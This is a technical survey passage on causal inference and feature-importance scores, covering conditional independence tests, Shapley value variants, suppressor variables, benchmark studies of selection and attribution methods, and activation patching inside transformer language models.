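An ordinary regression would show the uncertainty in its standard errors. If two features have a correlation of 0.95, the standard error of each weight is 3.2 times as large as it would be if they were uncorrelated. A list of features selected by the lasso does not show this uncertainty. Repeating the selection on subsamples can expose the instability, but a stable selection is not evidence of causation. In the system with X₃, for example, the lasso would select the same wrong feature almost every time if the samples were large.

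### The limits of independence tests

To infer a causal graph from data, an analyst needs to decide whether X and Y are independent given Z. If Z has a few categories, the analyst can test this within each category. If Z is continuous, such as age or blood pressure measured exactly, no two examples share the same value. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that no test can then work for all distributions. If a test wrongly reports dependence at most 5 per cent of the time in every case of conditional independence, it also detects real dependence at most 5 per cent of the time, whatever the sample size.

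A dependence on X can be hidden in fine details of Z. Suppose X is a coin toss, Y always equals X, and Z is an unrelated number recorded to ten decimal places. X and Y are then dependent given Z. Now suppose only the eleventh decimal place of Z is changed, so that it is odd when X is 1 and even when X is 0. The exact value of Z now determines X, so Y adds no information about X, and X and Y are independent given Z. Yet the recorded data are the same in both cases. Recording more decimals would not solve the problem in general, because X could be encoded in even later decimals or in a more complicated way.

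Such codes are implausible in nature, and useful tests rule them out by assumption. *Testing conditional independence under isotonicity* (2025) lists some of these assumptions, such as that the distribution of X changes smoothly with Z, or that the analyst already knows this distribution. Shah and Peters propose a test that predicts X from Z and Y from Z, then checks whether the two sets of errors are correlated. It avoids false alarms if both predictions become accurate quickly enough as the sample grows. But it can miss context-dependent features, because if X raises Y in one context and lowers it equally in another, the correlation between the errors can average out to zero.

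Researchers disagree about how much the theorem matters in practice. *Toward Scalable and Valid Conditional Independence Testing with Spectral Representations* (2025) presents it as part of the reason existing tests raise false alarms. In *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*, He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025) think that hidden dependence does not explain the common failures. They analyzed a widely used family of tests and found that errors in estimating how X and Y depend on Z played the key role in false alarms.

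Such an error can arise even in a simple case. Let Z be normal with variance 1, and let X = Z² + e₁ and Y = Z² + e₂. X and Y are independent given Z. But an analyst who fits straight lines will find no relation between Z and either variable, because the relation is U-shaped. The errors of both predictions still contain Z² and have a correlation of 2/3, so the analyst will wrongly conclude that X and Y are strongly dependent given Z. A more flexible regression would fix this case, but the theorem implies that no regression method can fix every case.

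### Assumptions about noise

Researchers can orient some arrows that independence tests leave open if they make assumptions about the noise. One common assumption is that an effect equals a function of its cause plus noise that is independent of the cause. If the function is a straight line and both the cause and the noise are normally distributed, both directions fit equally well. With curved functions or other kinds of noise, usually only one direction fits.

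For example, let X and e be independent fair coins with values 0 and 1, and let

Y = X + e.

When Y is modelled as X plus noise, the noise Y − X is 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the value of X. When X is modelled from Y instead, Y = 0 implies X = 0 and Y = 2 implies X = 1, but Y = 1 leaves X completely uncertain. The noise would then have to be zero for some values of Y and not for others, so it can't be independent of Y. An analyst who assumes independent additive noise will therefore correctly conclude that X causes Y. The same reasoning can distinguish a chain from a fork by showing which way the arrow between X and M points.

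If the assumption is false, the conclusion can be wrong even with unlimited data. Suppose Y is actually the cause and takes the values 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. X is 0 when Y is 0, 1 when Y is 2, and the result of a coin toss when Y is 1. Every combination of X and Y is as frequent as before, so the analyst will again conclude that X causes Y.

Sometimes neither direction fits, and the data contradict the assumption. In this example, however, only the wrong direction fits, and it fits perfectly. An experiment would distinguish the two systems, because setting X to 1 from outside raises the average of Y from 1 to 1.5 in the original system but leaves it at 1 in the other.

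## Which importance score answers which question?

Importance scores can disagree about a feature even when the data are unlimited and the causal graph is known, because they measure different things. Raskutti and colleagues classify scores by what a score of zero should establish. They distinguish five senses in which a feature Xⱼ may not matter, including the functional and causal senses already defined. X₋ⱼ stands for all the other features.

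- Marginal: P(Y | Xⱼ) = P(Y). The feature by itself carries no information about the target.
- Conditional: P(Y | Xⱼ, X₋ⱼ) = P(Y | X₋ⱼ). The feature adds nothing once all the others are known, so it is not strongly relevant in Kohavi and John's sense.
- Predictive risk: L₋ⱼ = L. Here L is the lowest average loss that any model in a chosen family can reach, and L₋ⱼ is the lowest it can reach without the feature.
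- Functional: The output of a particular model f never responds to the feature.
- Causal: Setting the feature from outside does not change the target.

The four-feature system X₁ → X₂ → Y → X₃ ← X₄, whose best predictor was 0.5·X₂ + 0.5·X₃ − 0.5·X₄, shows how far these senses can diverge:

| Does the feature matter? | Marginal | Conditional | Functional | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | Yes | No | No | Yes |
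| X₂ | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| X₃ | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| X₄ | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Predictive risk would give the same column as the conditional sense, because X₁ is the only feature whose omission does not reduce accuracy.

### When the meanings coincide

The marginal and causal senses coincide in an experiment that assigns the values of Xⱼ at random, because only an effect of Xⱼ can then make it associated with Y. However, the causal definition excludes some features that affect Y. If Y is the exclusive-or of two fair coins, intervening to set one coin leaves the probability that Y = 1 at one half, so the coin counts as causally irrelevant even though turning it over while the other stays the same always changes Y.

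The conditional sense coincides with predictive risk if the family of models includes the true probabilities and the loss is lowest only for those probabilities. Suppose X₁ is uniform between −1 and 1, and X₂ and Y both equal X₁². X₂ adds no information to X₁, but removing it increases a linear model's error because no straight line in X₁ fits Y. Squared error can cause the opposite mismatch. A feature that affects the spread of Y but not its average carries information about Y, but removing it does not increase the squared error.

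The conditional and functional senses coincide if the target is an exact, smooth function of the features, the model is that function, and the features vary freely enough that none determines another. The senses differ, for example, if X₁ always equals X₂ and the model returns X₁/2 + X₂/2, because the output responds to both inputs although either one is redundant given the other.

If a feature is independent of all the others, conditional irrelevance also implies marginal irrelevance. The reverse is false, as exclusive-or shows.

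### What the common scores measure

The next table gives five scores for the four-feature system, calculated for squared error and unlimited data.

| Feature | Correlation with Y | Permutation importance | Rise in error when left out | Gradient | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 0.58 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |
| X₂ | 0.82 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.97 |
| X₃ | 0.77 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.05 |
| X₄ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.17 | −0.5 | 0.12 |

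Correlation measures only the linear part of marginal relevance. Leaving a feature out and retraining measures its effect on predictive risk. X₂ is the only direct cause of Y, but leaving it out raises the error by just 0.17 because X₁ can partly replace it.

Permutation importance and gradients depend on the fitted function, and both are zero for a feature the model does not use. For a linear model fitted by least squares, shuffling a feature with weight w adds 2w²·var(X) to the squared error. X₃ and X₄ have weights of equal size, but X₃ has a variance of 5 and X₄ has a variance of 1, so the permutation importance of X₃ is five times as high.

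The gradient is the rate at which the output changes with one input, and in a nonlinear model it describes only a single point. Raskutti and colleagues calculated gradients for a network that recognises handwritten digits. For images that the network classified as "0" with near certainty, the gradients were close to zero for every pixel because the output had levelled off. Integrated gradients avoid this problem by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input to the actual input, then multiplying by the difference between the two.

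The result then depends on the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of a model that returns x₁·x₂. At the input (1, 1), each feature scores 1/2 if the baseline is (0, 0), but x₁ scores 0 and x₂ scores 1 if the baseline is (1, 0).

The Shapley value comes from a 1953 solution to the problem of dividing a team's winnings among its players. Let v(S) be the value of a set S of features, out of p in total. The score of feature j is

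φⱼ = Σ [|S|! · (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] · (v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)),

where the sum runs over every set S without j, and |S| is the number of features in S. This is the average amount that feature j adds when the features join in random order. In the table, v(S) is the reduction in squared error that the best predictor using S achieves. X₁ adds 1 when it joins first and nothing when it joins after X₂, and its average is 0.36. A positive Shapley value therefore doesn't mean that the best predictor needs the feature, a point Raskutti and colleagues make with a similar chain.

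None of the five scores measures causal effects. X₃ does not act on Y, but it has the highest score in three of the columns.

Raskutti and colleagues found similar disagreements in medical data. They trained a model to distinguish two types of breast tumour using 300 molecular measurements from 461 samples, then compared twelve scores. The protein beta-catenin scored high on integrated gradients because the predicted probability changed steeply with its level. But knockoffs, a method that tests conditional relevance by comparing each feature with an artificial copy, did not detect it. The average prediction hardly changed with the level of one microRNA, yet that microRNA scored high on knockoffs and the lasso. Some of the disagreement may instead arise because several of the scores came from separately trained models.

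### Two kinds of Shapley value

To explain a single prediction with Shapley values, an analyst has to decide what the model would return if only the features in S were known. There are two common choices:

observational: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]
interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].

The observational version fills in the missing features with values that are plausible given the known ones, while the interventional version draws values from the data regardless of the known ones.

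Suppose a model returns X₁ and ignores X₂, and the two features are normal with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. For the input (1, 1), the observational Shapley values are 0.6 for X₁ and 0.4 for X₂, because X₂ helps predict X₁ when X₁ is missing. The interventional values are 1 for X₁ and 0 for X₂.

Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions agree only if the features are mutually independent. The popular program KernelSHAP uses the interventional version by default. TreeSHAP, which is for models built from decision trees, offers both an interventional version and one that approximates the observational values. The name "interventional" is confusing because the intervention changes the numbers entered into the model, not the variables in the world.

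### Should a score describe the model or the data?

*Feature Relevance Quantification in Explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2020) bases its scores on the model's output. It distinguishes a variable in the world from the corresponding model input, a distinction that König and colleagues adopt. The inputs cause the output however the variables in the world affect each other, so an analyst can measure the inputs' effects without a causal graph of the world. On this view, X₂ in the last example should score zero.

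Even passively recorded data can identify the direct causes of a model's output. Chen and Bhatia (2025), in *Modeling and Discovering Direct Causes for Predictive Models*, prove that if every combination of input values can occur, an input directly affects the prediction exactly when the input and the prediction remain dependent given all the other inputs. The same test applied to the real target would also pick out X₃ and X₄. The test needs a lot of data, since 100 yes-or-no inputs have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations.

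One objection to setting inputs separately is that it creates combinations that never occur in the data. In *Relative Feature Importance*, König, Molnar and colleagues (2020) imagine two features, X₁ and X₂, that are always equal and unrelated to the target. Adding X₁ − X₂ to a model changes none of its predictions, because the difference is always zero. But shuffling X₁ breaks the equality and increases the error, so X₁ appears important. König and colleagues still consider such tests useful for safety, because the tests show how the model would behave on unusual inputs.

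Haufe and colleagues object that people usually want to learn about the world. A bank's model might show that a higher salary would get a loan approved, and users typically assume that it would also make the customer more likely to repay. An explanation of the model's function cannot support that assumption.

Definitions of fairness differ in the same way. Demographic parity requires the model's output to be independent of a protected attribute, which Raskutti and colleagues classify as marginal irrelevance. Counterfactual fairness requires that intervening on the attribute not change the distribution of outputs, which is causal irrelevance. Deleting ethnicity from a model guarantees only functional irrelevance, so a model that uses zip codes can still violate both definitions.

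Interventional Shapley values suit claims about how a model computes its output. Neither interventional nor conditional Shapley values suit claims about what affects the target, because both can give weight to features that the target causes and to suppressors.

### Separating direct from associated importance

An auditor who wants to know where the information in an input comes from can use relative feature importance, an extension of permutation importance. König and colleagues replace Xⱼ with a value drawn from its distribution given a chosen set of variables G, rather than shuffling it completely. This preserves the feature's relation to G and breaks its remaining links to the target and the other features. The score is the resulting increase in error. It equals ordinary permutation importance when G is empty and conditional importance when G contains all the other features.

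G can include variables the model wasn't trained on. In one simulation, C affected X₂, X₃ and Y, while X₁ and X₂ also affected Y. A linear model trained without C gave X₃ a weight of 0.67, although X₃ had no effect on Y. Relative to C, the importance of X₃ fell to zero, that of X₂ fell but stayed positive, and that of X₁ didn't change. An auditor who obtained C later could tell that X₃ mattered only because of its association with C. But X₃ would also score zero if it caused C and C caused Y, so the score doesn't show whether C is a confounder or a mediator.

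König and colleagues designed DEDACT to trace information from an input back to its sources and from a source to the inputs that carry its information. Suppose the earlier model without ethnicity returns Z + J, where Z is a number based on zip code and J is job experience. The target is Z + J plus noise. Z and J each have variance 1, ethnicity has a correlation of 0.6 with Z, and J is independent of both. Permutation importance is 2 for Z and 0 for ethnicity.

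DEDACT then replaces the shuffled Z with a value drawn from people of the same ethnicity. This reduces the error by 0.72, so ethnicity can account for 0.72 of the importance of Z. To trace the effect of ethnicity forwards, DEDACT shuffles both inputs and then redraws both from people of the same ethnicity. The error again falls by 0.72, and the whole reduction comes through Z.

In a simulation by König and colleagues, a model learned to diagnose prostate cancer from records that the blood marker PSA had wrongly influenced. PSA was not an input, but the model used cycling, which raises PSA. DEDACT attributed all of cycling's importance to PSA, which suggested that cycling should be removed from the model.

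The method needs no causal graph, so its indirect importance measures information that comes through an associated input, not an effect through a mediator. König and colleagues tested it only on two simulated linear systems with normally distributed noise, where the necessary distributions are easy to estimate.

Heskes, Sijben and colleagues (2020) do use a causal graph in *Causal Shapley Values*. Their value function is

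v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)],

so the features outside S respond as they would in the world. They split each feature's contribution into a direct part, from entering its value into the model, and an indirect part, from the resulting changes in other features.

Suppose X₂ = X₁ + noise, both have mean 0, and the model returns X₂. For the input (1, 1), each feature has a causal Shapley value of 0.5, and the contribution of X₁ is entirely indirect. If X₂ caused X₁ instead, setting X₁ would not change X₂, so its causal Shapley value would be 0. If the variables are normal, both cases could produce the same data distribution, and the observational Shapley value of X₁ would then be 0.5 in both.

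### Must an important feature be associated with the target?

Wilming and colleagues' proposal that only features associated with the target should have non-zero scores is called the statistical association property. Haufe and colleagues list permutation importance, gradients, integrated gradients and common forms of Shapley values among the scores that violate it. For example, X₄ is independent of Y but has a non-zero score in four of the five columns above. A common check on importance scores is to remove high-scoring features and see whether accuracy falls. This check doesn't expose these violations, because removing a suppressor also reduces accuracy.

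Scores computed for each feature alone, such as E[Y | Xⱼ] − E[Y], satisfy the property. But Martin and Haufe reply that these scores miss interactions such as exclusive-or. Haufe co-wrote both papers, so the reply comes from the same research group.

### A large breakfast that looks protective

Martin and Haufe therefore look for a score that includes interactions but gives suppressors no credit. They return to the patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test, with the equation

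glucose = 85 + 0.4·carbohydrates + 40·diabetes + noise.

Diabetes is 1 for 15 per cent of patients and 0 for the others, independently of breakfast. Carbohydrate intake has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 25, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Writing C for carbohydrates, G for glucose and Y for diabetes, the observational Shapley value of carbohydrates is

φ(C) = ½·[P(Y = 1 | C) − P(Y = 1)] + ½·[P(Y = 1 | C, G) − P(Y = 1 | G)].

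The first bracket is zero because breakfast and diabetes are independent. The second is not, because glucose is a collider. Consider two patients who both have a glucose reading of 140, which implies a 61 per cent probability of diabetes if nobody knows what they ate:

| Carbohydrates | Probability of diabetes | Shapley value of carbohydrates | Shapley value of glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 99.7% | +19 points | +66 points |
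| 100 | 2% | −30 points | +17 points |

The large breakfast appears to protect against diabetes. The same mechanism can make a real cause appear to have the opposite effect. In a second artificial example, a high body mass index raises the risk of diabetes and directly raises blood glucose, but ordinary Shapley values make it look protective.

The solution that Martin and Haufe propose, cc-Shapley (for "causal context"), replaces the amount that Xⱼ adds to a set S with

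E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)].

The analyst observes the feature in question but intervenes on its context. Setting glucose from outside removes the arrows into it from breakfast and diabetes, so breakfast provides no information about diabetes even when glucose is known. Carbohydrates therefore score zero for both patients. Glucose keeps its scores of 66 and 17 points because nothing in the graph causes breakfast, so intervening on breakfast gives the same result as observing it.

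In exclusive-or, each feature affects the target but is independent of it. Both features keep non-zero cc-Shapley scores, so strictly speaking, cc-Shapley violates the association property. It guarantees a score of zero only when the graph has no open path between a feature and the target. This is equivalent to having no association if the data are faithful to the graph, but exclusive-or data are not faithful because the features are independent of a target they affect.

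The cc-Shapley values also no longer add up to the difference between a patient's probability and the average. For the patient with the large breakfast, that difference is −13 points, but the values add up to +17.

In this graph, glucose has a high cc-Shapley value although it does not cause diabetes, so a high value does not identify a cause. The related do-Shapley method intervenes on all the features and measures the change in the target, and it gives both features zero. Those zeros are correct for choosing a treatment but don't help with diagnosis. The causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues measure changes in the model's output instead, and they still make a large breakfast look protective. For the patient whose carbohydrate intake was 100, carbohydrates score about −35 points because the model's output falls as carbohydrates rise with glucose held at 140.

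The correction works only if the graph is right. If an analyst wrongly assumed that breakfast affects both glucose and diabetes, and that glucose causes diabetes, cc-Shapley would also give carbohydrates about −35 points. Martin and Haufe tested the method on 3,000 random linear systems, using an algorithm to infer each graph from the data. When one feature acted mainly as a collider, intervening on it left the other feature's importance almost unchanged, as it should. But these systems had no hidden variables, and their noise was non-normal, as the algorithm requires.

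The amount of computation also grows quickly, because with 20 features each feature has more than half a million possible contexts. Hidden common causes are a more basic problem. If an unrecorded habit led to both large breakfasts and diabetes, observing breakfast would no longer be equivalent to setting it, and the score for glucose would be wrong.

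## How do selection methods do when the true relations are known?

Researchers can check selected features against the true relations if they generate the data themselves. Aliferis and colleagues did this with nine networks of 189 to 801 variables. Seven had known causal graphs. For the other two, they fitted graphs to real measurements of about 800 genes, one set from human lung tissue and one from yeast, and generated new data from those graphs. They chose 88 variables as targets and used each method to select features from samples of 200, 500 and 5,000 examples.

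### Distance from the target

Aliferis and colleagues scored a selection by counting the arrows between each selected feature and the nearest direct cause or direct effect of the target, ignoring which way the arrows point. They divided the average count by the average for all variables in the network. A score of 0 means every selected feature is a direct cause or effect, and a score of 1 is no better than random selection. Each range below covers different versions of one method.

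| Method | 200 examples | 500 examples | 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local causal method with false-discovery control | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Local causal method without it | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Univariate ranking | 0.34–0.39 | 0.33–0.35 | 0.43–0.44 |
| Recursive elimination | 0.52–0.56 | 0.49–0.51 | 0.56–0.57 |
| Elastic net | 0.71–0.78 | 0.67–0.72 | 0.73–0.78 |

The local causal method drops a feature once it finds that the feature is independent of the target given other features. False-discovery control is a filter applied beforehand. It keeps only features that are individually associated with the target and aims to limit chance findings to 5 per cent of those kept. Univariate ranking orders features by their individual association with the target and cuts the list where a classifier predicts best. Recursive elimination repeatedly trains a classifier and drops the features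 with the smallest weights. The elastic net is a lasso with an additional penalty on squared weights.

The elastic net's scores are below 1, so the features it selected were closer to the target than random ones, although Aliferis and colleagues write that it prefers features away from the target.

With 200 examples, the filter contributed more than the causal search. Without the filter, the local causal method did worse than univariate ranking. With 5,000 examples, the search contributed more. Limiting the method to holding one other feature fixed at a time raised its score with the filter from 0.04 to 0.18, and from 0 to 0.55 in the lung-cancer network. Holding one feature fixed may not be enough, because a distant feature connected to the target by two paths becomes independent of it only when both paths are blocked.

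### Why more data made univariate ranking worse

Univariate ranking was the only method in the table that clearly did worse with 5,000 examples than with 200. The averages for 200 examples leave out one of the nine networks, but that doesn't explain the decline, because leaving out the same network at 5,000 examples gives scores of 0.43 to 0.46. The decline was uneven across networks. For one version of the method, the score roughly doubled in two networks and improved slightly in two others.

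A likely reason is that the ranking measures how strong an association is, not how direct it is. Suppose the target has two independent direct causes, B and C, whose correlations with it are 0.9 and 0.3. If A affects the target only through B, and its correlation with B is 0.9, then its correlation with the target is 0.81. A therefore ranks above C, and more data make that order more certain.

The method cuts the list based on accuracy, which probably adds to the problem. In a small sample, many distant features have associations too weak to stand out from noise, and including them makes the classifier less accurate. With 5,000 examples, their associations are clear and including them barely reduces accuracy, so the cut-off gives no reason to remove them.

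### Wrong selections that predict well

Several methods that selected the wrong features predicted about as well as the local causal method. In one network, a target had five direct causes and effects. The local causal method found all five and one false positive nearby. Recursive elimination found four, along with many features scattered across the network. Four of the five can contain most of the available information about the target, and some of the scattered features may duplicate what the fifth would have added. Aliferis and colleagues also note that modern classifiers tolerate redundant and irrelevant features well.

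They found a similar pattern in 13 real datasets from fields such as medicine, finance and text classification. They compared their method with 43 alternatives, including one that used every feature, and found no statistically significant difference in predictive performance for 33 of them. An analyst who looked only at accuracy would therefore have had little reason to prefer one selection to another.

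### How far the network results can be trusted

Aliferis and colleagues developed the winning method, and the simulated data suited it. The method assumes that the data are faithful to the graph and that no common causes are hidden, and the simulations included every variable in each graph. Real data contain measurement errors and mixtures of different cells. Aliferis and colleagues reply that a method that fails on easy data is unlikely to succeed on harder data. This is a good argument against using the losing methods to find causes, but it doesn't show that the winning method would still score 0.04 outside the simulations.

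As a precaution, they fitted the gene network graphs with an algorithm that works differently from their own, but the fitted graphs are still not the true gene networks of lung cancer or yeast.

The score ignores direction, so a selection of only the target's effects can score 0. It doesn't penalise omissions, but it does penalise suppressors, even when the best predictor needs them. In the four-feature system X₁ → X₂ → Y → X₃ ← X₄, the best predictor uses X₂, X₃ and X₄, but this selection would score 0.67, because X₄ is one step from X₃ and the average feature is only half a step away. The penalty is smaller in large networks, where the average feature is much further away.

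### Images with built-in suppressors

In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) tested importance scores on artificial images of 8 × 8 pixels. They generated each image from the formula

x = λ₁·a·y + λ₂·d·ρ + λ₃·η.

The class y is −1 or 1, the distractor ρ is a random number unrelated to the class, and η is noise that is correlated across pixels. Pattern a places the signal in the upper left and lower left corners, and pattern d places the distractor in the upper left and upper right. The upper right corner therefore contains no information about the class, but a classifier can use it to remove the distractor from the upper left.

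Wilming, Budding and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 100 datasets of 1,000 images each. They judged importance scores by the probability that a random pixel with signal would score higher than a random pixel without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

- Permutation importance levelled off at about 0.6, even when the classifier was almost always right. So did LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the outputs for similar inputs.
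- SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, did moderately well. So did layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output among the inputs by working backwards through the network.
- The covariance between each pixel and the model output came close to 1, as did three related methods.

In one dataset, permutation importance and LRP gave the upper right corner much more importance than the lower left, where the signal is free of the distractor.

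The other 2023 paper by Wilming and colleagues helps explain these results. It derives formulas for many scores in the two-feature system introduced earlier, in which X₁ contains the target plus noise and X₂ contains only noise related to the noise in X₁.

| Score of the suppressor X₂ | Methods |
|---|---|
| Zero | Covariance with the model output; average output among examples with the same X₂ |
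| Not zero | Weights and gradients; permutation importance; partial dependence; integrated gradients; LIME; SHAP |

Partial dependence is the average output when the analyst sets X₂ to a given value in every example and leaves X₁ as it was. This average changes with X₂ because the model gives X₂ a weight. But in the real examples, the average output is the same at every value of X₂, because the model uses X₂ to cancel related noise in X₁.

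The importance assigned to the suppressor depends on the correlation between the noise terms. With the earlier variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the formulas give permutation importances of 1.91 for X₁ and 0.51 for X₂. With a correlation of 0.2, they give 2.00 and 0.06, and most users would ignore a suppressor with such a small share of the importance.

Counterfactual explanations, which describe the smallest change to the inputs that would reverse a decision, also involve the suppressor. With a noise correlation of 0.8, the smallest change alters X₂ slightly more than X₁. Someone who followed this as advice would put more than half their effort into changing a feature unrelated to the target.

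As in the network experiment, the criterion favoured methods the researchers had helped to develop. Both papers count a feature as important only if it is associated with the target, and covariance measures that association in these linear systems. A high score for the upper right corner is correct if the question is how the classifier computes its output.

### Do scores reflect what a model has learned?

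In 2019, researchers applied LRP to a classifier that sorted pictures of horses and cars, and LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark. The watermark was more common in one class, so the case became a prominent example of an importance score exposing a shortcut. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested in *Feature salience* whether such scores would highlight a watermark even if it were not a shortcut.

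They used 9,600 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs, to create three versions of the training data. In the first, 80 per cent of dogs and 20 per cent of cats had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each had one, so the watermark contained no information about the class. The third had no watermarks. They trained 25 neural networks on each version and tested them on all three kinds of image. The table shows how well the networks separated cats from dogs, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

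| Training data | Test: mostly on dogs | Test: equally common | Test: no watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Watermark equally common | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermark | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The first group of networks performed worse when the watermark no longer indicated the class, which showed that they had learned the shortcut. The second group had not learned it. A score that detects shortcuts should therefore give the watermark much more importance in the first group.

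Clark and colleagues tested five methods, including integrated gradients and two versions of LRP. For each image, they divided the average importance of pixels in the watermark's position by the average for the whole image. The ratio was about 2 when the test image had a watermark and about 1 when it did not, whichever data the network had been trained on.

Whether the test image had a watermark explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in this ratio, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been a shortcut or equally common during training explained only 2 to 3 per cent. A simple edge-detection filter, which uses no trained model, also gave the watermark high scores.

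Clark and colleagues conclude that the scores mainly reflect salience, meaning how much a part of the image stands out. To find out what makes it stand out, they reversed the colour code so that darker pixels had higher numbers, which left the pictures and their edges unchanged. Some methods, including one version of LRP, then gave the watermarked area less importance when the watermark was present. Others, including the second version of LRP, still gave it more. The first group seems to respond to pixel values and the second to edges.

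The integrated gradients formula makes scores depend partly on pixel values. With a baseline of zero, pixels with higher values tend to score higher, so reversing the colour code changes which pixels are favoured.

A second experiment used 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles and changed the brightness of whole images. Four of the five methods gave brightness more importance in brighter images and less in darker ones, whether or not brightness had been a shortcut during training. The fifth method, deconvolution (a variant of the gradient method), gave brightness extra importance in both darkened and brightened images, but only when brightness had been a shortcut.

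The scores do depend partly on how the networks were trained. Watermarks had higher importance scores in networks trained without them than in the other networks, and the training data explained up to 33 per cent of the variation in comparisons with these networks. The performance of these networks also fell from 0.90 to 0.87 or 0.85 when watermarks appeared, so the watermarks did affect their outputs. A high score could correctly describe that effect, but a user could not tell from it whether the network had learned a shortcut, as the 2019 example seemed to suggest they could.

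The effect sizes also depend on the design. A fainter watermark would probably have explained less of the variation. Clark and colleagues used only one type of neural network and each method's default settings, and they did not control how informative the animals themselves were.

### Ten simulated systems

Raskutti and colleagues tested a wider range of relations by simulating ten systems with 18 features each, 12 of which were pure noise. They measured the share of total importance that went to irrelevant features under each of their definitions of irrelevance. For each definition, at least one method did poorly, and some failures were due to limited data.

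Raskutti and colleagues tested a system whose target depended only on products of pairs of features, so leaving out either member of a pair should have increased the error. But with 500 examples, the fitted models did not learn the products well enough for leave-one-out importance to show this increase. Permutation importance did better, but the comparison was uneven because they applied it to the true function that generated the data, whereas leave-one-out importance required fitting new models.

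When each relevant feature had a near-duplicate, leaving out a relevant feature barely changed the error, so all six relevant features scored about as low as the noise features.

In a system with two causal chains leading to the target, a Shapley score based on prediction error gave more importance to the early links than any other method did. This is useful for finding indirect causes, but it is a mistake if the aim is to find features that add information once the others are known. In another system, hidden variables caused both the target and six of the 18 features. None of the features affected the target, so any importance score above zero would be a false positive if read causally.

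Even in a simulation, researchers can mislabel which features affect the target. Raskutti and colleagues classify the second feature in each near-identical pair as causally irrelevant. But their equation for the target includes both features, and raising the second by one raises the average target by 1.5.

### What simulations leave open about real data

With real data, researchers can often show that two scores disagree but not which one is right. For example, integrated gradients and knockoffs disagreed about beta-catenin in the breast-tumour data, and no experiment on the tumours had established what the protein does in them.

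Martin and Haufe tested cc-Shapley, which intervenes on the other features instead of observing them, on artificial and real data. Associations found with ordinary Shapley values could disappear or reverse with cc-Shapley values. Martin and Haufe could check these changes against the equations that generated the artificial data, but they had no such equations for the real data.

The benchmarks also can't show how common suppressors and other misleading features are in practice, because their designers decided how many to include and how strong to make them. Wilming, Budding and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the problem is hard to estimate and may differ between fields. They recommend that researchers simulate data resembling their own. The gene networks of Aliferis and colleagues are an example, but data generated from a fitted graph can contain only the relations that the fitting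 algorithm found.

An analyst can roughly estimate the number of suppressors in real data by counting the features that a model uses but that have no detectable association with the target. This count would miss suppressors that are weakly associated with the target, and it could include features that matter only in combination, as in exclusive-or.

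## How are direct and indirect effects measured inside a neural network?

Many of the obstacles to inferring causes from data disappear when the system under study is a trained model. Researchers know every equation in a neural network, can read every value exactly, and can set any part to any value and let the rest respond, so they don't need to infer effects on its output from observation alone. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) points out that researchers can observe the same sentence both with and without a change, which is impossible with a patient in a medical trial.

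The main difficulty is that a network's causal graph, although completely known, contains an enormous number of variables with no obvious meaning, as McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Hydra Effect*.

### The running sum in a transformer

A language model receives a text and returns a score, called a logit, for every word or word fragment that could come next. Most language models are transformers, which keep a long list of numbers at each position in the text. Every layer reads this list and adds its result to it, so the list is a running sum. Attention layers consist of several heads, which bring in information from other positions, while MLP layers process each position separately. After the last layer, the model divides the sum by its overall size, a step called normalisation, and converts it into logits.

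The logit of a particular word is therefore

w · (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / s,

where c₁ to cₙ are the starting values and the results that the components have added at the last position, w contains the weights for that word, and s is the size of the sum.

Direct logit attribution uses this formula to divide the logit among the components. Component i contributes w · cᵢ / s. If its result changed from cᵢ to c′ᵢ while everything else stayed the same, the logit would change by

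w · (c′ᵢ − cᵢ) / s.

McGrath and colleagues show that this is the component's direct effect, provided s is also held fixed. Calculating it only requires running the model.

A direct effect depends on which variables are held fixed. McGrath and colleagues hold all later layers fixed. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, hold only the other attention heads fixed, so they count a route through an MLP layer as direct.

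### Activation patching

To measure everything that follows from changing a component, researchers use activation patching:

1. Run the model on one prompt and save the component's result.
2. Run the model on another prompt, but replace the component's result with the saved one.
3. Let all later components respond, and compare the output with that of an ordinary run.

Vig and colleagues used this method to study gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent. After "The man said that", the figures were 31.5 and 2.4 per cent, so the ratio of "he" to "she" was more than 90 times as high. They measured how much of this change passed through a neuron by keeping the word "nurse" but giving the neuron the value it had for "man".

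They also patched attention heads, using sentences with "she" changed to "he". Patching 10 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small was enough to match the effect of patching all of them.

Vig and colleagues call the result of patching an indirect effect, whereas McGrath and colleagues call it a total effect. Both names are correct, because they treat different variables as the cause:

| Experiment | If the prompt is the cause | If the component is the cause |
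|---|---|---|
| Patch the component and let later components respond | Indirect effect through the component | Total effect |
| Patch the component and hold later components fixed | Effect along one path | Direct effect |
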